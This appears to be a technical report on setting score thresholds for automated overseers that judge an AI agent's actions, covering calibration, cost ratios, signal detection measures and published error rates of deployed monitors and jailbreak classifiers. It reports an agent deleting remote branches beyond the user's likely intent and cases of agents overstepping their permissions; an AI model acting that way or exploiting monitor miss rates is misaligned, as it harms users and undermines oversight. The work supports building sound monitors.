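# Setting decision thresholds for automated overseers with miscalibrated confidence

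## What the overseer reports and what a label has to decide

An automated overseer is a model that judges what another AI system has written or is about to do. It returns a verdict or, more usefully, a score from 0 to 1 giving the probability that the item breaks some rule. Developers rely on overseers because AI systems produce more than people can read, and because people who do read it soon stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an Anthropic experiment that inserted one plainly dangerous command into each session, the 1,053 paid testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so the comparison probably overstates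 the classifier's advantage, but the gap is large. Since August 2026, that classifier has screened commands by default on several paid plans.

An overseer reports a score, but software that acts on it needs a label, accept or reject. Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score at which accept turns into reject. Overseers often report probabilities that do not match how often violations occur, and letting a violation through rarely does exactly as much harm as stopping something harmless. Both facts affect where the threshold should be. Signal detection theory provides a way to handle them. Engineers developed it for radar, and psychologists adopted it in 1954.

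### An action with a score of 0.12

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match them, and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic's classifier answers yes or no. Suppose instead that an overseer returns 0.12, a 12% chance that the deletion is a violation. The software must still either run the command or reject it. With a threshold of 0.5, it runs the command and the branches are deleted. With a threshold of 0.10, it rejects the command, and the agent has to find another way or ask the user. Which threshold is better depends on how bad losing a branch is compared with an interruption, and on whether about 12% of the actions this overseer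 scores at 0.12 are in fact violations.

Blocking an action is the clearest case where a hard label is unavoidable. A benchmark that counts violations also needs one for each item, as does a developer filtering training data, since each example is either included or excluded. Other uses can keep the score. A review queue needs only a ranking, and a monitor that scores one item on several questions can combine the probabilities before applying a threshold.

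It is better to keep an overseer's score until a decision is needed, because turning it into a yes or no earlier can make detection measurably worse. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a model called Jev as a detector of ten kinds of alignment failure, including sycophancy, deception and prompt injection. In one comparison, they turned each of Jev's answers into a yes or no at 0.5 and then combined the answers in a rubric. On 9 of 10 benchmarks, this ranked failures less accurately than the best single direct question whose probability was kept, by a median of 0.137 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

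### Where scores come from

The simplest method is to ask the overseer for a score. A monitoring prompt in *Back to Basics* (2026) requests a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests reading it as the probability that the agent behaved inappropriately. But a score of 50 on this scale means having no idea whether anything suspicious happened, which doesn't fit that reading. If one action in a hundred is a violation, a monitor with no evidence either way should report 1. Another prompt in *Back to Basics* caps certain outcomes at 30 however badly they harm the task, so a score that looks like a probability also depends on the kind of misbehaviour.

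Other prompts request a judge's confidence in its own answer, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tested several wordings. If an overseer reports confidence of 0.88, its violation score for the branch deletion is 0.88 if it labeled the deletion a violation, but 0.12 if it labeled it acceptable. Software that compares the raw confidence with a threshold would treat the two cases alike.

Stated probabilities also cluster on a few values, and no threshold can separate items that share a score. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes a continuous score that uses the model's internal probabilities for every possible next token (a word, part of a word or a digit). When a model writes "95", for example, it also gives some probability to 8 as the tens digit and to 0 as the units digit. The continuous score is ten times the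 expected tens digit plus the expected units digit.

Token probabilities can also replace the stated number. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, uses the probability of the token "unsafe" as its score. For a yes-or-no question, one rescales the probabilities of the two answers to sum to 1, because the model always assigns some probability to other text.

Token probabilities and stated confidence can disagree badly. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared them on 490 pairs of answers, using each to estimate the probability that answer A beats answer B. In the group with the highest token probabilities, which averaged 0.98, A won 61% of the time. In the group with the highest stated probabilities, which averaged 0.88, A won 76% of the time. Both methods were overconfident, token probabilities much more so. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*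 (2026) concludes that token probabilities are no longer uniformly preferable. On its three benchmarks, a recipe for stated confidence improved calibration, and recent flagship models kept their accuracy under it, while models from before 2025 lost some. But *Evaluation Pitfalls* found that stated confidence got worse under stricter evaluation while token probabilities held steady. It seems unsafe to assume either is better for a given model, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) says any evaluation should name the signal it tested.

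Typed decision models are a newer source of scores. Such a model takes a text or record, a question about it and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without generating text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) identifies three properties of these models. The caller sets the permitted answers with each request, whereas a conventional classifier's answers are fixed in training. The model can take many questions about the same material at once, and it answers each without access to the others. The probabilities are the intended output, for other software to threshold, rank or route on.

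*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) defines these probabilities formally. Given material s, question q and answers o₁ to oₖ, one shared function computes a number zⱼ for each answer, and the probability of answer j is exp(zⱼ/T) divided by the sum of exp(zₗ/T) over all k answers. The constant T, called the temperature, sharpens the probabilities when it is small and flattens them when it is large. An overseer usually answers a yes-or-no question ("is this a violation?"), and its score is the probability of yes.

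TypeSafe released Jev, the first commercial model of this type, on 15 September 2026, but has not published its architecture or training data. Jev is fast and cheap. A pass over 19 benchmarks cost Guo and colleagues 63 times less than the usual language-model judges. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals, which is coarse when violations are rarer than one in a hundred.

The format itself may contribute little. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers from the first days after the release and found no independent accuracy advantage over ordinary token probabilities. In one matched comparison, both readouts reached an accuracy of 0.761. Most of the papers had not run that comparison, so the question is still fairly open. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It also tested Laya, a small open model with the same interface. One version of Laya returned valid answers quickly,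 but they were nearly useless for choosing the better of two responses, because it picked whichever came second, in both orders, on 1,037 of 1,500 pairs.

### Counting the errors

Even a good overseer makes mistakes, because the same evidence can appear in cases that should be flagged and cases that shouldn't. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 30 can come from either, so no threshold separates the two groups without error.

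A threshold therefore gives each item one of four outcomes. The software either rejects a violation (a hit) or accepts it (a false accept), and it either rejects an acceptable item (a false reject) or accepts it (a correct accept). The table takes two pairs of example rates from Swets and colleagues and applies them to 1,000 items, of which 100 are violations. The base rate, the share of items that are violations, is 10%.

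| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 95 |
| False accepts | 20 | 5 |
| False rejects | 180 | 450 |
| Correct accepts | 720 | 450 |
| Hit rate (hits ÷ all violations) | 80% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate (false rejects ÷ all acceptable items) | 20% | 50% |
| Precision (hits ÷ all rejected items) | 31% | 17% |
| False omission rate (false accepts ÷ all accepted items) | 2.7% | 1.1% |

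As in signal detection theory, a "strict" threshold requires a lot of evidence before a rejection, and a "lenient" one requires little. A stricter overseer therefore rejects less often, which is the opposite of what some readers may expect.

Precision depends on the base rate, but the hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not, as long as the kinds of violations and acceptable items stay the same. With 10 violations in the 1,000 items instead of 100, the strict threshold yields 8 hits and 198 false rejects, and precision falls from 31% to 4%. Anthropic reports that its full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous (an assumed figure), about 8 of every 48 blocked calls would be dangerous. With only 52 cases, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly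 9% to 30%.

In this report, "positive" means violation, so a false positive is a false reject and a false negative is a false accept. Anthropic uses the same convention, but some other sources don't. Brom counts a correct answer as positive, so his false positive is a wrong answer that the software accepted, which is a false accept here. The model in *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which marks benchmark answers, also outputs the probability that an answer is correct, so that probability has to be subtracted from 1 to get a violation score.

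Moving the threshold from strict to lenient raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It climbs from the corner where the software rejects nothing to the corner where it rejects everything. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, which is how many times more likely a violation is to get exactly that score than an acceptable item is. A better overseer has a higher curve. The area under the curve, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable item, with ties counting half.

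### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged even though correct probabilities become wrong. Ranking and calibration are therefore separate qualities. The example below uses two toy overseers and 100 actions, 12 of them violations, to show how much the two qualities can differ.

Overseer A gives each of the 12 violations a score of 0.12 and each of the 88 acceptable actions a score of 0.03. Its discrimination, the ability to rank violations above acceptable actions, is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But its probabilities are badly wrong, since every action scored 0.12 is a violation. A threshold of 0.5 lets all 12 violations through, while a threshold of 0.10 produces no errors.

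Overseer B gives all 100 actions a score of 0.12. Its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is perfect because exactly 12 of the actions are violations. But the scores are useless for deciding which actions to accept, since the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold either accepts every action or rejects every action.

If A gives the branch deletion a score of 0.12, the deletion is certainly a violation, but the same score from B is only the base rate. Renumbering the scores can fix A but not B. Calibration is a property of groups, as Brom stresses. Even when an overseer is well calibrated, a score of 0.12 means that about 12% of actions with that score are violations, which doesn't prove whether this deletion is one of them.

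Jev looks more like A than like B. Guo and colleagues found a median AUROC of 0.886 across 31 benchmarks, but Jev's average probability on a benchmark differed from the true share of failures by a median of 0.125. The difference between ranking and labels may also explain why two results on wording seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues gained only 0.006 in AUROC from more pointed questions, whereas *TypedBench* (2026) reports that restating the same rule changed its strongest model's accuracy by 24 points. If a new wording raises or lowers all scores together, the ranking stays the same but many labels change. This explanation is a guess, since the tasks also differed, but a threshold set under one wording cannot be trusted under another.

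### The running case

The calculations from here on use one invented example. An overseer judges 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations, so the base rate is 1%. Its evidence about each action falls on a single scale. The evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds of action, with a mean of 0 for acceptable actions and 2 for violations. The sensitivity index, d′, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations, so here it is 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92. Real evidence rarely fits such simple distributions exactly, although Swets and colleagues report that ROC curves from real data usually differ only a little from the idealised shape.

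A false accept adds 20 units of loss and a false reject adds 1, a ratio of 20 to 1. Correct labels add none. Accepting every action would produce a loss of 2,000 and rejecting every action 9,900, so an overseer is useful only if its labels produce a loss below 2,000.

Well-calibrated probabilities in this stream are lower than intuition suggests. A violation is about 7.4 times as likely as an acceptable action to produce evidence of exactly 2, the average for violations. But acceptable actions outnumber violations by 99 to 1, so an action with that evidence has only about a 7% chance of being a violation. A well-calibrated score of 0.12 for the branch deletion would therefore mean that the evidence against it was stronger than the evidence against a typical violation.

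## Fix the costs and compute the threshold that sound probabilities would need

If an overseer's scores are sound, meaning well calibrated, the best threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error.

### From costs to a threshold

Take one action with probability p of being a violation, and write C_FA for the cost of a false accept and C_FR for the cost of a false reject. Accepting the action is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FA. Rejecting it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FR. Rejection is at least as cheap when (1 − p) × C_FR ≤ p × C_FA. Solving for p gives the rule:

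reject when p ≥ C_FR / (C_FR + C_FA)

At the running case's cost ratio of 20 to 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. Accepting and rejecting lead to the same expected loss at this score. Among 21 actions that each score exactly 1/21, one is a violation on average. Accepting all 21 lets it through, for a loss of 20, and rejecting all 21 stops 20 acceptable actions, which also loses 20.

Neither the base rate nor d′ appears in the rule. A sound probability p already accounts for the base rate of violations. The value of d′ affects how many actions get high scores, but not what to do with an action that has a given score.

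Correct labels may have costs too. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives the threshold from the values of all four outcomes, so each cost becomes the cost of an error minus the cost of the correct label for the same case. For example, if somebody has to investigate every violation the software stops, the cost of that investigation is subtracted from C_FA.

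Flores and colleagues also point out that the scores don't have to be sound everywhere. Items scored above the threshold only need to have a violation rate higher than the threshold, and items scored below it a lower rate. This is easier to meet than full calibration, but still hard at a threshold of 0.048. Jev's average probability was typically off by 0.125, more than twice the threshold itself.

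Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same rule to alerts in a security operations centre, where analysts decide which signs of intrusion to investigate. They set the cost of a missed attack at 10 and of a needless investigation at 1, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 0.0909. In a simulation on recorded network traffic, they report a loss orders of magnitude lower than with badly aligned confidence displays. This comparison somewhat overstates the threshold's benefit. The badly aligned condition used uncorrected scores as well as a cut-off of 0.7, so the gain comes from changing both, and the cut-off was an assumption about how analysts behave.

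Their design also includes a safeguard that can never have an effect. It escalates "high uncertainty" alerts even when they fall below the threshold, but it defines high uncertainty as a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, and the software already escalates everything above 0.0909. The mistake is easy to make because doubt about what an item is peaks at 0.5, while the decision whether to escalate it is closest near the threshold.

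### The same rule as a likelihood ratio

Signal detection theory states the rule in terms of evidence instead of probability. Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. With no cost for correct labels, it is:

reject when likelihood ratio ≥ ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FR / C_FA)

Bayes' rule connects the two versions. The odds that an action is a violation, p/(1 − p), equal the prior odds (the odds before anyone saw the evidence) multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the evidence. The probability rule means rejecting when p/(1 − p) is at least C_FR/C_FA. Replacing p/(1 − p) with the product and dividing by the prior odds gives the likelihood-ratio rule. In the running case, the required ratio is 99 × 1/20 = 4.95. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/99 by 4.95 gives odds of 1/20, or a probability of 1/21.

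In practice the two versions differ in where the base rate comes in, and it is easy to count it twice. If the scores are sound for the stream in question, the threshold is 0.048 and needs no further correction for rarity. If a developer instead calibrated the overseer on a benchmark in which half the items were violations, the same rule still requires a likelihood ratio of 4.95, but that now corresponds to a score of 4.95/5.95, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.048 on those scores would reject a great many harmless actions.

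### The running case solved

With the running case's two normal curves, evidence of strength x has a likelihood ratio of exp(2x − 2), which equals 4.95 at x = 1.80. This value is the criterion, the amount of evidence the overseer requires before it calls an action a violation, and it is 0.80 above the midpoint between the two means.

About 58% of violations and 3.6% of acceptable actions produce evidence at least that strong, so the software catches 58 of the 100 violations and wrongly rejects about 356 acceptable actions. The 42 violations it accepts add about 841 to the loss, bringing the total to about 1,197.

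With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer would catch only 10 violations and wrongly reject 5 actions, for a loss of about 1,810. Accepting every action would give a loss of 2,000. So the default threshold of 0.5 achieves less than a quarter of the reduction in loss possible with this overseer, even though its probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

At the best threshold, 86% of rejections are wrong, or about six mistakes for each violation caught. Violations are so rare that most actions with strong evidence against them come from the tail of the acceptable ones. The threshold is still right because catching one violation saves as much as 20 wrong rejections lose, and the overseer reaches 20 mistakes per violation only among actions right at the threshold. Someone who audits the rejections may well conclude from the six-to-one ratio that the threshold is too low. If frequent wrong rejections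 make users ignore or disable the overseer, C_FR should include that harm.

### Where the cost ratio comes from

Somebody has to choose the cost ratio, because no calculation can supply it. Scurich, John and Burns treat it as a value judgment in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, which studies how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses a risk score to pick passengers for expedited screening. In their view, the officials' current process already contains an implicit trade-off between the two errors, and it may neither give the best safety nor be acceptable to everyone affected. Once the trade-off is stated, signal detection theory can combine it with the base rate and the quality of the score.

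In their calculations, "positive" means low-risk, so a false positive is a risky passenger whom the TSA waves through, which is a false accept here. One of their examples gives the wrong percentage. If a false accept costs three times as much as a false reject, their formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1 when 75% of passengers are low-risk, not the 25% they state.

Most people can't say what a violation costs, but they can often say how many acceptable actions they would let the software stop to prevent one. That number is the cost ratio. Swets and colleagues also suggest settling for a ratio when nobody can estimate the costs and benefits separately. Translating the ratio back into a threshold before using it is a helpful check. Someone who says 20 has agreed to reject an action that is 95% likely to be harmless, and if that sounds absurd to them, they probably meant a lower number.

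The cost of a false reject depends on what happens next. Anthropic reports that in Claude Code it is usually a single retry, in which the agent reconsiders and finds another way. But after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user, or ends the process if no user is available. A third consecutive false reject therefore costs far more than the first.

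The harm from false accepts varies even more. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 (a reversible change, such as overwriting a scratch file) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company), with deleting rows from a production database at 7. A single ratio would average over all of these and fit few of them. Separate thresholds make more sense where the software can distinguish the kinds of action. A ratio of 2 gives a threshold of 0.33, and a ratio of 200 gives 0.005.

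Rearranging the formula shows that a threshold t implies a cost ratio of (1 − t)/t, whether or not anybody intended it. The strict and lenient thresholds that Swets and colleagues use for mammography are probabilities of cancer of 0.05 and 0.02, which imply that missing a cancer is 19 and 49 times as bad as a false alarm, respectively. The cut-off of 0.7 that Chowdhury and Tanvir attribute to analysts implies a ratio of 0.43, as if a needless investigation were more than twice as bad as a missed attack. Probably nobody holds that view. The branch deletion has a sound score of 0.12, so rejecting it is right if losing the branches is at least 7.3 times as bad as an interruption.

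This reading requires sound scores. If they are not, t should equal the observed share of violations among items that score close to the threshold, and estimating that share requires labelled cases.

### When people disagree about the ratio

Suppose a product manager puts the ratio at 10 and a security engineer puts it at 40. The table gives the loss under each ratio for the running case, which shows how much their disagreement matters.

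| Threshold set for | Loss if the true ratio is 10 | Loss if it is 20 | Loss if it is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 10 (0.091) | 716 | 1,274 | 2,390 |
| Ratio of 20 (0.048) | 777 | 1,197 | 2,038 |
| Ratio of 40 (0.024) | 1,016 | 1,308 | 1,893 |
| Accept everything | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If the threshold is set for a ratio of 20, the engineer and the manager each calculate a loss about 8% higher than at their own ideal threshold. If it is set for the engineer's ratio of 40, the loss by the manager's estimate is slightly higher than with no overseer. The loss curve is fairly flat near its lowest point, so an error of a factor of two in the ratio is tolerable here, and it is probably not worth spending more time on whether the ratio is 15 or 25. The default threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to an error of a factor of 20, which raises the loss by half.

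A misplaced threshold also adds more to the expected cost when the overseer's score is good than when it is poor. Scurich and colleagues calculated the expected cost per passenger with equal error costs and equal numbers of low-risk and other passengers. The best threshold gave a cost of 0.40 with a d′ of 0.5, and 0.07 with a d′ of 3. A badly misplaced threshold pushed both towards 0.50. This is a reason to revisit the threshold whenever the overseer is upgraded to a better model.

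The calculation assumes that nobody is trying to stay just below the threshold. The TSA doesn't assume this, so it selects passengers for expedited screening partly at random, with a higher chance for better scores, to keep an attacker from counting on it. The randomness raises the expected cost because some passengers are not screened as the best cut-off would dictate. With a d′ of 2, as in the running case, Scurich and colleagues found that a moderate amount of randomness raised the expected cost from 0.16 to 0.30. Their calculation doesn't include the benefit of deterrence, so it doesn't settle whether the increase is worthwhile.

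### Budgets instead of costs

Some organisations would rather set a limit than name a cost ratio. They might cap the share of acceptable actions that the software stops, cap the share of accepted actions that are violations, or require a minimum precision. Swets and colleagues describe setting a maximum tolerable false-alarm rate, say 10%, and then choosing the threshold that catches as many violations as that cap allows. This approach suits cases where the limit is real, for example when a contract fixes an error rate or when three people can review only 100 rejections a day.

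A tight cap on one kind of error can make the other kind much more frequent, which is easy to overlook. Scurich and colleagues show that with a d′ of 2, limiting one kind of error to 1% means making the other kind about 62% of the time. With a d′ of 1, that rate is about 90%.

The next table applies several budgets and other common rules to the running case, assuming sound probabilities. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would minimize cost.

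| Rule | Score threshold | Violations caught | False rejects | Precision | Loss | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 1,810 | 1 |
| Precision of at least 50% | 0.31 | 18 | 18 | 50% | 1,651 | 2.2 |
| Highest F1 | 0.16 | 32 | 67 | 32% | 1,429 | 5.2 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 1% | 0.13 | 37 | 99 | 27% | 1,355 | 7.0 |
| False omission rate of at most 0.5% | 0.065 | 51 | 246 | 17% | 1,216 | 14 |
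| Lowest cost at 20 to 1 | 0.048 | 58 | 356 | 14% | 1,197 | 20 |
| Highest hit rate plus correct-accept rate | 0.01 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% | 1,888 | 99 |

Setting a budget still implies a judgment about costs. A manager who requires at least half of all rejections to be correct is implicitly treating a missed violation as about twice as bad as a false alarm. Under that requirement, the overseer misses 82 out of 100 violations.

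The false omission rate is easy to confuse with the cost threshold. A cost threshold limits the risk of the riskiest accepted action, while a false-omission budget limits the average risk across all accepted actions, most of which are nearly safe. At the lowest-cost threshold, the riskiest accepted action has a 4.8% chance of being a violation, but the average across accepted actions is 0.44%. A false-omission budget of 0.5% lets through individual actions with a risk of up to 6.5%.

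Mixing up the two leads to thresholds that are either too loose or too strict. If somebody reads 4.8% as an acceptable average, they can accept every action, since only 1% of all actions are violations. If somebody wants an average of 0.5% and sets the score threshold at 0.005, the software wrongly rejects about 2,550 actions and the loss rises to about 2,727, well above the loss from having no overseer.

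Because the budget limits an average, a fall in the base rate can also make the overseer look unnecessary. If the base rate fell to 0.4%, accepting every action would meet the 0.5% budget, and a developer who looked only at the budget could switch the overseer off. The cost rule would still reject any action with a risk of 4.8% or more. One advantage of a budget is that a developer can check it directly against labelled cases, although meeting it on one sample does not guarantee meeting it on the next.

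### Cost ratios hidden inside accuracy and F1

Many evaluations use the threshold that gives the best value of some summary measure. That choice also sets a cost ratio, which usually goes unmentioned.

Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight, as Flores and colleagues note. In the running case, the threshold of 0.5 is right 99.05% of the time and the lowest-cost threshold only 96.0%. Accepting everything is right 99.0% of the time, so the policy with the highest cost of the three ranks a close second by accuracy. Flores and colleagues discuss a measure called net benefit, which corrects this by weighting the correct labels. At a ratio of 20, each violation caught counts as 1 and each correct accept as 1/20, which ranks the thresholds in the same order as cost does.

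F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, and people often recommend it for rare events because it ignores the many correct accepts. It equals twice the number of hits divided by the number of rejections plus the number of violations. Rejecting one more action that has probability p of being a violation adds 2p to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the overseer can reach.

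Maximizing F1 is an odd way to set a threshold, because the cost ratio it implies depends on how good the overseer is. In the running case the highest F1 is about 0.32, so the threshold is 0.16 and the implied ratio is 5.2. If a better overseer with a d′ of 3 took over the same stream, the highest F1 would be about 0.63 and the implied ratio would drop to about 2.2, even though deleting somebody's branches would be just as harmful. F1 may still be useful for roughly comparing overseers, but it shouldn't be used to set the threshold.

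Measures built only from the hit rate and the correct-accept rate have a different problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses g-mean², the product of the two rates, to summarise how well a monitor detects misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning. It is a reasonable measure for comparing models, which is how OpenAI uses it. But a developer who chose a threshold by maximising it in the running case would get the midpoint between the two distributions, the last row of the table. With a base rate of 1%, that threshold is right only if a false accept is 99 times as bad as a false reject.

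Scurich and colleagues do something similar in their introduction, where they choose a cut-off by adding the two rates and describe the point on the ROC curve nearest the upper left corner as generally optimal. The cost formula they give a few pages later supports adding the rates only when the required likelihood ratio is 1.

### What published error rates imply

AI companies seldom state a cost ratio for the classifiers they deploy, but we can work out a range for it from a pair of error rates. The classifier in Claude Code has two stages. The first is a fast filter, which Anthropic instructs to err toward blocking. It wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of the real cases in which the agent overstepped. The second, slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged. With both stages, false rejects fall to the 0.4% reported earlier and misses rise to 17%.

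If one call in 1,000 is again dangerous, then over 10,000 calls the filter alone would make about one fewer false accept than the full pipeline and about 809 more false rejects. It would be better only if a false accept were at least 780 times as bad as a false reject. Using no classifier would make 8.3 more false accepts than the full pipeline and 40 fewer false rejects, which is better only below a ratio of about 5. The full pipeline is therefore the best of the three for ratios between about 5 and 780. At a ratio of 20, its loss is 74, compared with 200 for no classifier and 862 for the filter alone.

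The upper figure is uncertain because it depends on a difference of about five actions among 52, and it would fall to about 77 if one call in 100 were dangerous. But when a false reject usually leads to one retry, a ratio above 780 seems plausible for a command that could wipe a production database. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

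Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training), allow a similar calculation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that they cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. When it described the successor system, it said the earlier one had increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. If one query in 10,000 were a jailbreak attempt of the tested kind, the classifiers would refuse about 47 extra harmless queries for each jailbreak they stopped. If one in 100,000 were, they would refuse about 466. Either number seems low if a successful jailbreak could help somebody make a weapon, and high if most produce nothing worse than rude text. The true numbers may be lower, because the increase in refusals was not statistically significant in the original test.

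Other disclosures give detection or miss rates without false-alarm rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that its monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. It acknowledges friction for benign users but gives no false-alarm rate alongside those figures, so outsiders can't work out the trade-off. Anthropic likewise reports that the improved Claude Code classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but gives no matching figure for false rejects.

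Sometimes a company describes the ratio in words. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic accepted a high number of false positives in biology, where the software passes blocked requests to a less capable model, because misuse could be catastrophic. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, which amounts to lowering the threshold. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide margin in cybersecurity but reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Without the miss rates, we can't tell whether the classifiers got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or now just let more of both through.

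## Find out whether the overseer cannot see the difference or is too strict or lenient

A developer can use labelled cases to measure an overseer's discrimination separately from its readiness to reject. Accuracy mixes the two, but signal detection theory uses the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to calculate one number for discrimination and another for readiness to reject.

### Estimating d′ and the criterion

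Write H for the hit rate, FA for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

Both formulas follow from the running case's two normal curves, with means of 0 and d′, if the overseer rejects anything above x. The share of acceptable actions above x gives z(FA) = −x, and the share of violations above x gives z(H) = d′ − x. Subtracting z(FA) from z(H) gives d′. Averaging the two and changing the sign gives c = x − d′/2, the criterion's distance above the midpoint between the means. A positive c means the overseer is strict, so it rejects rarely, and a negative c means it is lenient.

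Each rate uses only violations or only acceptable actions, so the labelled sample doesn't need the same base rate as the stream. This helps when violations are rare, since 400 random actions from the running case would include only about four violations. The invented example below uses 200 violations and 200 acceptable actions instead.

| | Overseer J | Overseer K |
|---|---|---|
| Violations rejected, out of 200 | 140 | 83 |
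| Acceptable actions rejected, out of 200 | 60 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| z(H) | 0.524 | −0.215 |
| z(FA) | −0.524 | −2.170 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 1.96 |
| c | 0 | 1.19 |
| Accuracy on this sample with the best criterion | 70% | 84% |
| Loss in the running case as it stands | 3,570 | 1,319 |
| Loss in the running case with the best criterion | 1,883 | 1,232 |

J is poor at telling the two kinds of action apart, and moving its criterion in either direction lowers its accuracy on this sample. K's criterion is misplaced, and moving it could raise K's accuracy by 14 points even if K got no better at telling them apart.

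Whether an overseer is too strict or too lenient depends on how its c compares with the best criterion for the costs and base rate. That criterion is zero when violations are as common as acceptable actions and both errors cost the same. In the running case it is well above zero, so J, with a c of 0, rejects far too much and loses more than the 2,000 lost by accepting everything. K is also too strict, but only by about 0.37.

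*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports two real models that accuracy fails to distinguish on a benchmark about when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on cases that need the tool and cases that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64, and they separated the two kinds of case about equally well. But their criteria were +0.76 and −0.64, so on that benchmark Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

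### Perfect rates and unequal spreads

If an overseer catches every violation in the sample, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count of rejections and one case to each total:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (violations + 1)

FA = (false rejects + 0.5) / (acceptable actions + 1)

Dong and colleagues apply the adjustment to every rate, not only the extreme ones, to keep the estimates comparable. It lowers K's d′ from 1.96 to 1.90.

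The correction makes d′ finite, but it doesn't add information to the sample. An overseer that catches 50 violations out of 50 gets a z(H) of 2.33, and one that catches 500 out of 500 gets 3.09, so the second d′ is 0.76 higher only because the sample was larger. When a rate is close to 0, a few errors more or fewer can also change d′ substantially. If K had wrongly rejected one acceptable action instead of three, its d′ would be about 2.4, and if it had wrongly rejected six, its d′ would be about 1.7.

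The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for violations and acceptable actions. Suppose it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for acceptable actions, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for violations. Moving the criterion from 1 to 2.5 then raises the calculated d′ from 1.67 to 2.17, so the overseer seems to have improved although only its criterion changed.

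Dong and colleagues retrained the model Qwen3-8B to be more likely to answer Yes. On one benchmark, its criterion then moved by 1.99 and its d′ rose by 0.72, but its AUROC fell by 0.01.

To check for unequal spreads, one can apply several thresholds to the overseer's scores and plot z(H) against z(FA). With normal evidence the points fall on a straight line, whose slope s is the standard deviation for acceptable actions divided by the one for violations. A slope of 1 means equal spreads. For other slopes, a corrected measure is:

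d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, this gives 1.57 at both criteria. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) defines s the same way, but its printed formula multiplies z(H) by s, which is correct only for the inverse ratio. The paper reports slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 for three language models, so it isn't safe to assume equal spreads. When scores are available, it is simplest to compute the AUROC and convert it with d′ = √2 × z(AUROC), as *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) does. The result doesn't depend on the overseer's criterion.

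### What moves a language model's criterion

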